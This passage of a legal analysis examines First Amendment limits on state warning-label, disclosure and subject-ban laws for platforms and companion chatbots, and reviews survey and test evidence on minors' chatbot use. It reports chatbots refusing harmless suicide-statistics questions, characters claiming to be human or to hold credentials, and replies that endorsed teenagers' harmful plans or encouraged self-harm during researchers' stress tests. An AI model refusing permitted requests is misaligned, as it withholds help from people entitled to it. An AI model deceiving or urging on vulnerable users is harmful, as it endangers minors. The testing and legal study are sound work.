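NetChoice has also sued over Minnesota's law, which goes further than Colorado's. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in April, platforms would have to show every user, regardless of age, a state-approved warning about mental health at every visit. Users would have to acknowledge "the potential for harm" or leave the site, and could not permanently turn off the warning. Platforms could not add words that made the warning less prominent, even to explain that the message was the state's. The law was due to take effect on July 1, but Hoggard reported that day in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026) that it was on hold during the litigation. In August the state was still asking the judge to reject the challenge, arguing that there was "little risk" of chilling speech, according to MediaPost's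 *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).

Starting in January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 56 requires platforms to show minors a warning taken from the Surgeon General when they first open the platform each day. After three hours of use, platforms must show it again for an unskippable 30 seconds, and then once an hour. Bilyk (2026), in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*, reported in October on a First Amendment suit against the bill.

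On November 13, NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring state-approved warnings on platforms with potentially addictive features, according to CNA's *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1. Platforms must show the warnings to everyone except users they have reasonably found to be over 17, according to *Tech group challenges New York's social media warning law ahead of January* (2026). A company that wants to spare adults the warnings therefore has a reason to check ages. NetChoice relies on the Colorado injunction, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. No ruling had been reported in either the California or the New York suit by early December.

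The differences between these laws could affect how courts rule. Minnesota's law is the hardest to defend on burden because it shows the warning to adults as well as children and restricts what platforms may add. California can cite a named official's statement, but companies can reply that the statement is still only an opinion.

### Why terms of service are different

Courts have been much more willing to uphold laws that make a platform publish its own rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that they have upheld required disclosures of terms of service under a less demanding test when the information was factual and uncontroversial. In 2022, for example, the Eleventh Circuit refused to block the parts of Florida's social media law that made platforms publish their content standards and announce changes to them. It reasoned that users give their data and attention in exchange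 for these services, so they are consumers who should know the terms of that exchange. The Supreme Court later vacated that judgment in *Moody* for unrelated reasons.

The same Eleventh Circuit ruling upheld the block on Florida's requirement that platforms thoroughly explain every post removal. Platforms remove so many posts that complying would have made moderation prohibitively expensive. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It found that those reports, like the risk reports in the state's design code, forced companies to give opinions on contentious subjects.

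A state could probably require a chatbot company to publish its minimum age, whether it allows romantic role-play with minors, and whether it saves their conversations. The company knows its own rules, and publishing them wouldn't commit it to any view about the world. Parents might find these disclosures more useful than a general warning. States could also enforce them as promises, as Kentucky is trying to do with Character.AI's safety claims.

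### Four statements a chatbot may have to make

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires all four statements that legislators most often want from a chatbot. Small changes in wording could affect how a court treats each one, as these invented examples show.

| Subject | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Being an AI | "You are chatting with an AI, not a person." | "This AI does not care about you." |
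| Taking a break | "You have been chatting for three hours." | "You have had enough. Log off now." |
| Suitability for minors | "Our terms require users to be 18." | "Companion chatbots damage young minds." |
| Crisis help | "You can call or text 988 at any time." | "This chat is making you worse. Call 988." |

The statement that a chatbot is an AI is the easiest to defend because it is a fact about the company's own product, anyone can check it, and no political movement disputes it. It also keeps users from mistaking the chatbot for a person, and preventing mistakes was the original purpose of *Zauderer* review. Some critics of Colorado's law want to limit that review to correcting misleading advertisements, while several appeals courts have extended it to other disclosures. If the product might pass for a person, an AI notice has a good chance of being upheld under either reading, but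 the other three statements can be defended only under the broader one.

A company could cite *NIFLA* and argue that the notice is unjustified because everyone on an app called Character.AI already knows that the characters are AI. A good answer is the allegation in *Garcia* that many of the characters insisted they were real people. A state should collect transcripts of such conversations before it goes to court. A company could also rely on Martínez and argue that the notice isn't commercial speech, but the notice describes a particular product. Even under strict scrutiny, the state could hardly deliver the message itself instead of requiring the notice, because it isn't present when a character tells a child that it is human.

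Requiring a company to add that its AI "does not care" about the user would be riskier. Most developers would probably agree with the statement, but philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings, and a state can't rely on *Zauderer* to make a company take a side in that debate.

How often a chatbot must display a warning matters because its replies are often short. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco health warning that had to fill a fifth of every soda advertisement, because it could drown out the advertiser's own message. A notice at the start of a conversation and every few hours afterward takes up little of the conversation. But if a 29-word disclaimer follows every reply, and the replies are as short as "I'm here," disclaimers make up most of the conversation.

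A break reminder is harder to defend because it is advice, and advice is neither true nor false. The closest precedent is Colorado's timed pop-ups. In *WLF Urges Tenth Circuit to Reject Colorado's Effort to Dilute First Amendment* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objected that the pop-ups would regularly prod young users to stop using the app. Colorado answered that they were brief and that several platforms already showed similar ones. That helps show the burden is small, but it also suggests that voluntary reminders might be enough. A state can avoid much of the problem by requiring a clock instead, which reports only how long the user has been chatting.

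The statement that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors is the one most like the warnings that courts have blocked. "May" and "some" make it hard to prove false, but it is still a judgment rather than a fact. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois law that made shops put an "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit. The court distinguished the sticker from a cigarette warning because whether a game is too explicit for minors is a matter of opinion. Whether a chatbot is "unsuitable" is at least as subjective. Better evidence of harm would help a state, particularly if it supported a narrower statement about a specific risk. Without that evidence, the state would be safer requiring a company to display its own age limit.

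A crisis line referral is factual and almost nobody objects to it, but it might not qualify for review under *Zauderer*. The Court refused to apply that test in *NIFLA* partly because the required notice advertised someone else's services, and the 988 line isn't the chatbot company's service either. A court that read *NIFLA* literally would apply a stricter test, which the referral might well pass. Preventing suicide is as compelling an interest as a state can have, and a notice that appears only after a user mentions suicide burdens very little speech. A chatbot can also give the referral to a teenager while they are writing about suicide, which a public campaign can't do.

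That argument is weaker if the trigger is too broad. Software that adds the helpline number whenever the word "suicide" appears will interrupt a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, and if the number appears in every reply, she may stop reading it. The choice of helpline could matter too. If a state required referrals only to counselors who shared its views on gender identity, for example, it would raise the kind of controversy that defeated the clinic notice in *NIFLA*.

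### Interrupting a conversation

Companies object that a forced interruption changes the conversation. NetChoice compared Colorado's law to requiring warnings before films and songs and on book jackets, according to MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026). A chatbot notice can be more intrusive than those warnings because it may appear mid-conversation. If a teenager is writing a ghost story with a chatbot that plays the ghost, a notice that the chatbot is software spoils the scene.

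The best precedent for the companies is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina made professional fundraisers tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, holding that even if the statement was commercial on its own, it was "inextricably intertwined" with a plea for a cause, so the whole conversation had full protection. Weiser and colleagues answered that Colorado's pop-up was separate from the platforms' choices about posts.

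How closely a chatbot disclosure rule resembles the one in *Riley* depends on where the words appear. A banner above the chat leaves the dialogue unchanged, and the company can label it as a legal notice. Requiring the character itself to say "I am an AI" changes the dialogue, so it is much closer to *Riley*. Voice products have no room for a banner, but they could give the notice before the conversation starts or in a different voice.

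States reply that the interruption corrects a likely deception. A reader knows that a novelist invented the characters, but a message from a companion chatbot looks just like a text from a friend, including the dots that show someone is typing. If a product works by making users forget that they are talking to software, a reminder has to disturb that illusion to be useful. This is a strong argument for AI notices, at least when the user might be confused. It doesn't justify break reminders, because a user who has been chatting for three hours hasn't been deceived about anything. States have to defend crisis referrals on safety grounds instead.

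The companies' objection also assumes that the conversation is protected speech, but a company could object to the required words even if it isn't. Martínez judged Colorado's notices by what they would make platforms say. Under that approach, a chatbot company could challenge a required statement it disagrees with before any court decides whose speech the rest of the chat is.

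## 2023 to 2026: laws that forbid named subjects

A law that forbids a subject removes words from a conversation rather than adding them, as a required warning does. No other kind of chatbot rule comes closer to dictating what a model says. Most rulings on such laws concern social media posts, and the most important one concerns a human counselor. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have said the First Amendment likely bars laws that make platforms remove content because of its subject or viewpoint.

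### The Texas filtering rule

Texas passed the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act in 2023. It required social media platforms to adopt a strategy for keeping certain content from users they knew to be minors. This content included material that is obscene as to minors and anything that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying, harassment, grooming or sexual exploitation. The state attorney general could enforce the rule, and the parents of an affected child could ask a court for an injunction.

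Two trade associations sued. On August 30, 2024, two days before the act took effect, a judge in the Western District of Texas issued a preliminary injunction against the filtering rule. The judge applied strict scrutiny because a platform had to examine what a post said to decide whether a minor could see it. The rule failed because it covered too much speech, restricted it more than necessary and left the same ideas available elsewhere. For example, a teenager could read the philosopher Peter Singer's case for physician-assisted suicide on Google Books but could not watch his lectures on YouTube. The US District Court for the Western District of Arkansas later quoted this example. The Texas judge also found the rule vague.

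A group of students and several other plaintiffs brought a second case, *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, in which the US District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) issued another preliminary injunction. One plaintiff, a 16-year-old, expected to lose access to songs that mention suicide and to arguments for legalizing marijuana. Another, Brandon Closson, posts about living with bipolar disorder. He had used a comic video of a gorilla drinking beer to warn people with the disorder against a last drinking binge before getting sober, and he feared that platforms would hide it.

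On July 24, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the trade associations' injunction for a different reason. Section 230 shields websites from liability for what other people post, and Judge Dana Douglas concluded that the Texas rule required platforms to monitor and remove such posts. Texas replied that it punished platforms only for lacking a proper strategy, whether or not a post had hurt anyone. Douglas thought this argument would let states turn the lawsuits that Section 230 bars into statutory duties. Because federal law overrode the rule, she did not decide the free speech question.

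Judge James Ho dissented in part. He considered a platform's selection of posts to be its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. He also wrote that the First Amendment doesn't stop states from shielding children from harmful content, citing only his own earlier dissent.

A chatbot company probably couldn't win the way the trade associations did, because its own model generates the replies. They are hard to describe as information from someone else, except perhaps where a reply quotes a web page. A court reviewing a chatbot version of the Texas rule would therefore have to answer the question that Douglas avoided.

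The Fifth Circuit also threw out the students' injunction. The students had not shown a substantial risk that the law would lead any platform to hide a particular post. YouTube had said only that it "may need" to filter too much, and the court wanted evidence of what platforms were likely to do. People who sue as listeners also need a "concrete, specific connection" to a speaker.

That holding could make some chatbot laws hard to challenge. In the Ohio case, two Sixth Circuit judges refused to let NetChoice assert the rights of children who use its members' platforms. If a court took both positions, a chatbot company could sue only over its own speech, and teenagers might be unable to sue until a chatbot had refused one of their requests. A boy who talks to the same companion chatbot every evening has a more specific connection to it than the Texas students had to unnamed posters, but he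 would still have to persuade the court that someone on the other side of the conversation counts as a speaker.

Mississippi has a similar law, but as the US District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi describes it, platforms don't have to stop minors from deliberately searching for content or specifically requesting it. This exception is a sensible compromise for social media because it focuses the rule on what platforms push on children. For a chatbot, it would exempt nearly everything, since almost every reply answers a request.

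### Arkansas and the crime it already had

One part of Arkansas's Act 901 dealt only with suicide and self-harm. A platform faced a penalty of up to $10,000 if it "knowingly and willfully" connected a child under 16 with content promoting either, and the child then died by suicide or was seriously injured in an attempt. Judge Brooks included this part in his preliminary injunction of December 2025.

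The state had drafted this rule more carefully than the rest of the act. Brooks thought its knowledge requirement made it clear enough to survive the vagueness challenge. But liability always depended on what the content said, so he applied strict scrutiny. The act's exemption for conduct protected by the First Amendment didn't help either, because content that promotes suicide is generally protected and applying the exemption would have canceled the rule.

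As a less restrictive means, NetChoice proposed enforcing Arkansas's existing law against encouraging another person's suicide. Brooks ruled against the state because it offered no argument or evidence that prosecutions under that law would be less effective. He also found the act underinclusive because Netflix could keep showing *13 Reasons Why*, a series that graphically depicts a suicide, while YouTube might be liable for showing a child clips from it.

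A state defending a chatbot law could answer the point about the existing crime much better than Arkansas did, because prosecutors can charge a person who encourages a suicide on social media, but there may be nobody to charge when a chatbot does so. Prosecution under the Arkansas law is also an alternative only if a law against encouraging suicide is itself constitutional, which Brooks did not have to decide.

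### *Chiles v. Salazar*

States have also tried to avoid strict scrutiny by classifying the words they regulate as health care. Colorado did this in 2019 when it banned conversion therapy for minors. The state cited a mental health crisis among teenagers and evidence linking the therapy to depression and suicide attempts. A licensed counselor who broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of her license.

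The trial court and the Tenth Circuit denied Kaley Chiles a preliminary injunction to protect her conversations with clients. Both courts accepted that she only talks with her clients, but they classed the talk as treatment. In their view, Colorado's law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so the state needed only a rational basis for it.

The Supreme Court reversed on March 31, 2026, by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it a "therapeutic modality". He relied on two earlier cases about laws that mostly govern conduct. In one, California had used a law against disturbing the peace to prosecute a man whose jacket bore a vulgar slogan about the draft. In the other, the federal government had applied a ban on supporting terrorist groups to people who wanted to teach such groups to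 settle disputes peacefully. The Court treated both applications as restrictions on speech, although it upheld the second.

Colorado's fallback was that states have always regulated substandard care, even when it consists of words. It pointed to medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice suits. Gorsuch found that none of these traditions resembled the Colorado law:

- Licensing laws traditionally check a person's qualifications and don't dictate opinions. The first state law licensing counselors dates only from 1976.
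- Informed consent rules accompany a physical procedure, which would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it.
- A malpractice plaintiff has to prove an injury, while Colorado could punish a counselor who had harmed nobody.

He added that psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's theory, a state could have barred counselors from affirming gay clients at that time.

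The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without striking down the law. SCOTUSblog reported that the majority strongly hinted that the ban on talk would fail strict scrutiny. The majority gave no weight to the clients' age when choosing the level of scrutiny, although the law protected only minors.

Justice Kagan's concurrence, which left the treatment of viewpoint-neutral health rules undecided, rests on her view that strict scrutiny guards against officials who want to suppress ideas. Where that danger is small, the Court has sometimes relaxed the test, as it recently did for a trademark rule. She noted that regulating medical care may involve restricting speech, and that such restrictions will generally refer to the speech's content but may pose little danger of suppressing ideas.

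Justice Jackson, dissenting alone, thought Colorado was regulating a treatment delivered through talk. She argued that a standard of care always favors some viewpoints over others. A state may forbid a doctor to encourage a patient's suicide, or a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, and nobody considers these rules censorship. The majority did not discuss either example, but both are difficult for its opinion because the rules discriminate by viewpoint in the same way Colorado's did. The best answer is that rules this narrow might survive strict scrutiny.

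### Therapy when no therapist speaks

NetChoice calls *Chiles* "a direct warning" to states whose AI bills prohibit certain outputs. NetChoice is right that a state can't defend a ban on chatbot therapy by calling the conversation a treatment. But Gorsuch wrote about the right of every individual to decide how to speak. A chatbot is not an individual, so a company would still have to show that the ban overrides its own expressive choices or its users' right to read. Gorsuch also relied on the free exchange of ideas as a way of finding truth, which supports protecting readers as well as speakers.

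A state's most promising reply is based on licensing. Gorsuch accepted that states may check the qualifications of people who practice a profession. A chatbot has no such qualifications, so a state could argue that it is only applying the ordinary rule against unlicensed practice. Because Chiles had a license, the Court did not decide whether a state may require one for talk alone.

States let unlicensed people do much of the work that licensed professionals do. Colorado's lawyer conceded at oral argument that life coaches could lawfully give the advice that Chiles wanted to give. A state that lets a life coach or a youth pastor console an unhappy 15-year-old has to explain why it forbids a chatbot to do the same.

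Jackson's dissent is of limited use to a state defending a chatbot law. She would have given a professional's words less protection because patients depend on the professional's expertise and are owed duties in return, including a duty not to harm them. A chatbot doesn't belong to a profession with such duties. Kagan's suggestion likewise concerned doctors' and counselors' offices. A state could argue that a child who confides in a chatbot depends on it just as heavily and has fewer safeguards. That is a good reason to regulate, but it doesn't place chatbots within the tradition Jackson relied on.

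The wording of a ban would matter too. A law could define therapy fairly specifically, as diagnosing or treating a mental disorder. "Emotional support" is far broader. It includes telling a boy whose dog has died that you are sorry, and a chatbot that withheld those words might do him more harm than good. A court would probably find a ban on emotional support both overinclusive and vague.

States can much more easily regulate false claims of credentials, such as those Kentucky accuses some Character.AI characters of making. The First Amendment protects some lies, but falsely claiming professional training to customers of a commercial service is close to fraud. A state could forbid such claims without restricting the advice itself. *Chiles* also leaves more room for lawsuits over actual injuries than for bans, because requiring proof of injury leaves some space for protected speech.

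### What a state may forbid outright

A legislature can avoid strict scrutiny by confining a ban to speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

Material that is obscene as to minors is the clearest example. The SCOPE Act's filtering rule covered such material, and the Fifth Circuit kept that part blocked only because users had supplied the posts. A company whose own model writes an explicit scene for a 14-year-old couldn't use that defense. The state would still have to follow the legal definition, which excludes an answer about contraception because it has serious value for minors, and a kiss in a romance because it isn't patently offensive.

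Solicitation means asking someone to commit a crime. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect offers to provide child pornography or requests for it. If a chatbot asks a girl for nude photographs of herself, that is such a request, and a state could require companies to prevent it. By contrast, a character who offers to sell cocaine in a detective story isn't proposing a real sale.

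Speech integral to a crime is unprotected as well. Gorsuch wrote in *Chiles* that the speech must have a "close causal connection to some separately unlawful conduct". Chatbot messages that coached a teenager through buying pills from a dealer would meet that requirement, but messages that explained why people take such pills would not.

Legislators most want to keep suicide out of these conversations, but encouraging suicide does not fit these categories well. Suicide is generally not a crime in the United States, so encouraging it is neither solicitation of a crime nor incitement, which the Supreme Court limits to speech intended and likely to produce imminent *lawless* action. Two state courts have nevertheless ruled on how far a state can go in punishing people who talk others into suicide.

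### Two prosecutions over suicide

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman. He sought out people who were thinking of killing themselves, made false suicide pacts with them and recommended a method. An Englishman and a Canadian student died after corresponding with him. Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide.

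In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck the words "advises" and "encourages" from a state law. Suicide was not illegal, so the court refused to treat Melchert-Dinkel's messages as incitement or as speech integral to a crime. It applied strict scrutiny and found the two verbs too broad because they could cover someone who merely supports a right to die or tells a friend that her choice is understandable.

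The court upheld the ban on assisting under the same test. It read "assists" to mean enabling a particular person to commit suicide, and said that words alone can do this if they instruct the person in a method. It sent the case back, and a trial judge then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the Englishman's suicide.

Massachusetts had no such statute in 2014, when Conrad Roy, who was 18, killed himself in his truck. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, who was 17, had pressed him for days to do it. When he became frightened and got out of the truck, she told him by phone to get back in, and she did not call for help. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter.

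Massachusetts's highest court affirmed Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). It treated her words as integral to the crime, which it described narrowly as recklessly pressuring a vulnerable person until that person loses the will to live and dies as a result. The court distinguished this from comforting or even helping a mature adult who faces a terminal illness and has decided to die.

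The Massachusetts reasoning looks weaker after *Chiles*. Gorsuch asked for a connection to *separately* unlawful conduct, and Carter's manslaughter consisted almost entirely of what she said. The Minnesota route is safer because it treats the law as a restriction on speech and justifies it as narrow enough. But both courts required that the speaker address a particular person and contribute directly to that person's death, and under both rulings a general defense of suicide remains lawful.

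A chatbot rule could likewise forbid companies to let a chatbot instruct a minor in methods of suicide, or urge a minor who has disclosed suicidal thoughts to act on them. It would not cover novels, debates about assisted dying or accounts by people who survived an attempt. This rule restricts one side of a subject, so a court would examine it closely, but it has a better chance of being upheld than a ban on discussing self-harm.

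It would also miss some of the worst conversations. The last messages to Sewell Setzer gave no instructions and never mentioned death, so they would almost certainly fall outside Minnesota's definition of assistance. A prosecutor relying on *Carter* would have to argue that affection can amount to pressure when the user has already talked about suicide.

### Whose intent?

Melchert-Dinkel and Carter each knew whom they were addressing, but a chatbot's developer usually doesn't. This is a problem because most categories of unprotected speech depend on the speaker's state of mind.

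The criminal law distinguishes four mental states. People act purposely if they want a result and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They are reckless if they see a serious risk and ignore it, and negligent if they should have seen the risk but did not. Solicitation and incitement require purpose. A seller of obscene material must have some knowledge of what it contains. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required at least recklessness for threats. Negligence is usually not enough. In the Arkansas case, Brooks wrote that a "should have known" standard does little to reduce the danger that a vague law poses to speech.

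Models can pursue a goal through many steps, but what a model writes in character is poor evidence of its intent. One character may write that it wants the user to die, while the same model playing another character would write the opposite. Even if a model had something like a purpose, a state could not jail or fine it, so the finding would matter only if the law attributed that purpose to the company, as it often does with employees' intent. A legislature could try to write such a rule, but a judge might well treat it as strict liability, since the company would be liable however careful it had been.

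It is usually clear that a developer doesn't intend its model to encourage suicide, because companies don't want their customers to die and they train models to refuse to encourage it. The exception is a person who writes instructions telling a character to threaten or pressure users. The instructions record that person's intent, whether they work for the company or are another user.

Whether a company knows of the harm is a closer question. Suppose its tests show that its chatbot encourages self-harm in three of every 10,000 simulated conversations with distressed teenagers. With millions of users, the company can be nearly certain that some child will receive such a reply, but it can't say which one. The law doesn't usually treat statistical certainty as knowledge of a particular harm. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, but prosecutors don't charge them with murder for it.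 In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about a federal antiterrorism statute, the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for an attack merely because they knew that the Islamic State used their services.

Recklessness is the best standard for chatbots because a court can judge it from a company's records. The court could ask what the tests found, whether a fix was available, what it would have cost and whether the company released the product anyway. *Carter* already applies this standard to words that lead to a suicide. A company whose chatbot gave three bad replies in 10,000 might not be reckless if it had tried every known remedy, while one with a lower rate might be if it had ignored an easy fix.

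States may argue that they shouldn't have to prove any state of mind, because the requirement exists partly to keep people from silencing themselves out of fear, and a model doesn't fear prosecution. But its developer does. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only books they had read, and the public would lose access to the rest. A developer can't read its chatbot's replies in advance, so strict liability would push it to block whole subjects, even when a frightened teenager asks for help.

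If courts decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, this objection would be much weaker, and a state could punish companies for bad replies much as it does for defective toys. Until then, a legislature would be safer making a company liable only when it knows from tests or complaints that its chatbot gives minors such replies and consciously disregards the risk.

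## 2025 and 2026: evidence that chatbots harm minors

To justify a narrow law against replies that a company knows to be dangerous, a state can cite the replies themselves. A broader law needs evidence about minors in general. Correlations were not enough to justify California's law in *Brown*, although a state needs less proof under intermediate scrutiny. Since 2025, researchers have learned a lot about how many minors use chatbots but much less about how that use affects them.

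### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, taken in fall 2025. Sixty-four percent used chatbots. Fifty-seven percent had used one to search for information, 54 percent to get help with schoolwork, 16 percent for casual conversation, and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

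A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) had reported that 72 percent of 1,060 teenagers had used an AI companion. Much of the gap with Pew's numbers probably comes from the wording. Common Sense, which campaigns for children's safety online, counted ChatGPT as a companion if a teenager used it as one. Michael Robb, who worked on the survey, wondered whether some teenagers had counted ordinary chatbot use too, according to Education Week (2025). About a third of respondents also came from a non-random panel, as eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) notes. If a state tells a judge that most teenagers have AI companions, the company will answer with Pew's numbers.

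Younger children use chatbots too, although most of the popular ones set a minimum age of 13. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Fifty-eight percent of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. Among all the chatbot users surveyed, 17 percent said one had told or shown them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

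The best figures on mental health come from the research organization RAND. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure was 13.1 percent in a similar survey from early 2025, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). Both samples included adults. Among minors in the later survey, the unweighted figure was about 16 percent. Only 23 respondents in that survey were under 15, so it is weak evidence about the youngest users.

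Futurism reported that 19 percent of 1,000 high school students said that they *or a friend* had used AI for a romantic relationship. Several students could have had the same friend in mind, so this widely reported figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of students have had such a relationship.

Surveys also depend on what children remember and admit. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux et al., 2026) avoided this problem by analyzing what 3,363 minors typed into AI apps on devices with Aura, a parental monitoring app. Of the 42,355 records, each covering one child's use of one app on one day, 62 percent involved using AI as a tool, 15 percent violence, 15 percent sexual role-play and 8 percent romantic role-play. Violence and sexual or romantic role-play were relatively more common among younger users.

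These are shares of days, not of children, so a few heavy users could account for much of the role-play. The families had chosen to monitor their children, and six of the nine authors work for Aura. The app recorded only the child's side of each conversation, so the researchers could see that a child had asked for a sexual scene but not whether the chatbot had written one.

### What chatbots tell invented teenagers

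Researchers studying chatbots' replies to children usually write the child's messages themselves. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then collected 1,200 replies to the same 60 prompts and judged 53 percent of them harmful. Those replies came through OpenAI's interface for software developers, however, not through a teenager's account.

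The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten chatbots in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He posed as troubled teenagers and proposed six bad ideas to each chatbot, such as a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none opposed all six.

A third test bears on the argument that parental controls are a less restrictive alternative. Education Week (2025) reported in November that testers turned on parental controls wherever a chatbot offered them. After thousands of exchanges, they concluded that the chatbots did not reliably respond safely to teenagers' mental health questions. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist involved in the work, said that all of the chatbots had failed to recognize serious conditions and direct the user to trusted people. A state could use this result to argue that existing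 controls don't solve the problem, though the company could reply that better controls would.

For a 2025 article in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain, who also led the RAND surveys, and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the riskiest questions but were inconsistent about those of intermediate risk. Gemini often declined even harmless ones, such as requests for statistics. The questions were single messages and did not come from users identified as minors, so the study can't show how a chatbot behaves after months of conversation with a child, which is what Sewell Setzer's mother complained about.

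Tests like these can prove that a product will give a particular reply, but not whether the reply hurt anyone or how often real children receive it, since the testers choose the prompts. Testers could easily put the same questions to a search engine. Without that comparison, which matters under *Brown*, the tests can't show that the chatbot's replies are worse than what the search engine would find.

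The results also go out of date quickly. The companies have replaced the main models tested in 2025, and a judge asked to uphold a law in 2027 will want to know what current products do. A state can cheaply repeat the tests shortly before a hearing. The March 2026 survey gives a partial update. Among children who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, 39 percent said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support. Some of the other 61 percent may not have needed that information because they only wanted advice about, for example, a quarrel with a friend.

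### Loneliness, distress and the problem of cause

Children who use AI more are lonelier on average. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54 percent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Average happiness was 7.9 out of 10 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI. But the survey counted reading AI summaries in search results as AI use, which few people treat as a form of companionship.

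Other surveys asked more directly about emotional use. According to The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), more than half of middle and high school students turned to AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that these students were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. The sample of more than 5,500 students came only from 21 schools and districts enrolled with The Jed Foundation. uOttawa researchers found that, among 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 through 12, about 21 percent had used a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, and these students were more likely to have serious emotional problems.

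These surveys measured use and distress at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Some students may have attempted suicide before they first used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed study, told NPR that AI might be contributing to the distress or that distressed students might be seeking out AI. Anne Maheux, who led the typing study, suspects from preliminary data that both are true.

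Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence of cause, but the main ones followed adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. A state would quote its finding that people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. A company would quote the results from a broader and more stable measure of social connection, where chatbot use predicted no significant change, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

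*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports equally mixed results. Students who felt more supported by chatbots later had more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. But after accounting for social anxiety, greater perceived support predicted slightly less loneliness. The researchers warned against treating any of these associations as causal.

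Randomized trials deal with this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships.

In the larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so that finding is a correlation even though the trial was randomized. Every group used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell from the trial how participants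 would have fared without it.

A state's lawyer could fairly object that averages can miss the worst harm. If a chatbot contributed to a suicide attempt by one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 people would probably include no such case. Evidence of rare harms has to come from transcripts, medical records and incident reports. JCOTS found that companies are not subject to effective incident reporting or independent safety testing, and that there is little population-wide evidence that chatbots cause harm. It still recommended legislation because some users had suffered extreme harm.

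### What a ban would take away

In the later RAND survey, 91.7 percent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, though most of them chose "somewhat" rather than "very". McBain and colleagues caution that the respondents may have been responding to flattery rather than good advice. But for many teenagers the alternative is no help. The same article cites a finding that four in ten teenagers with a recent major depressive episode received no mental health services.

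In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, Stanford researchers reported that 3 percent said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students were adults who had chosen to use the app, and the researchers relied on their self-reports. A judge who gives little weight to self-reported harm should also give little weight to this self-reported benefit.

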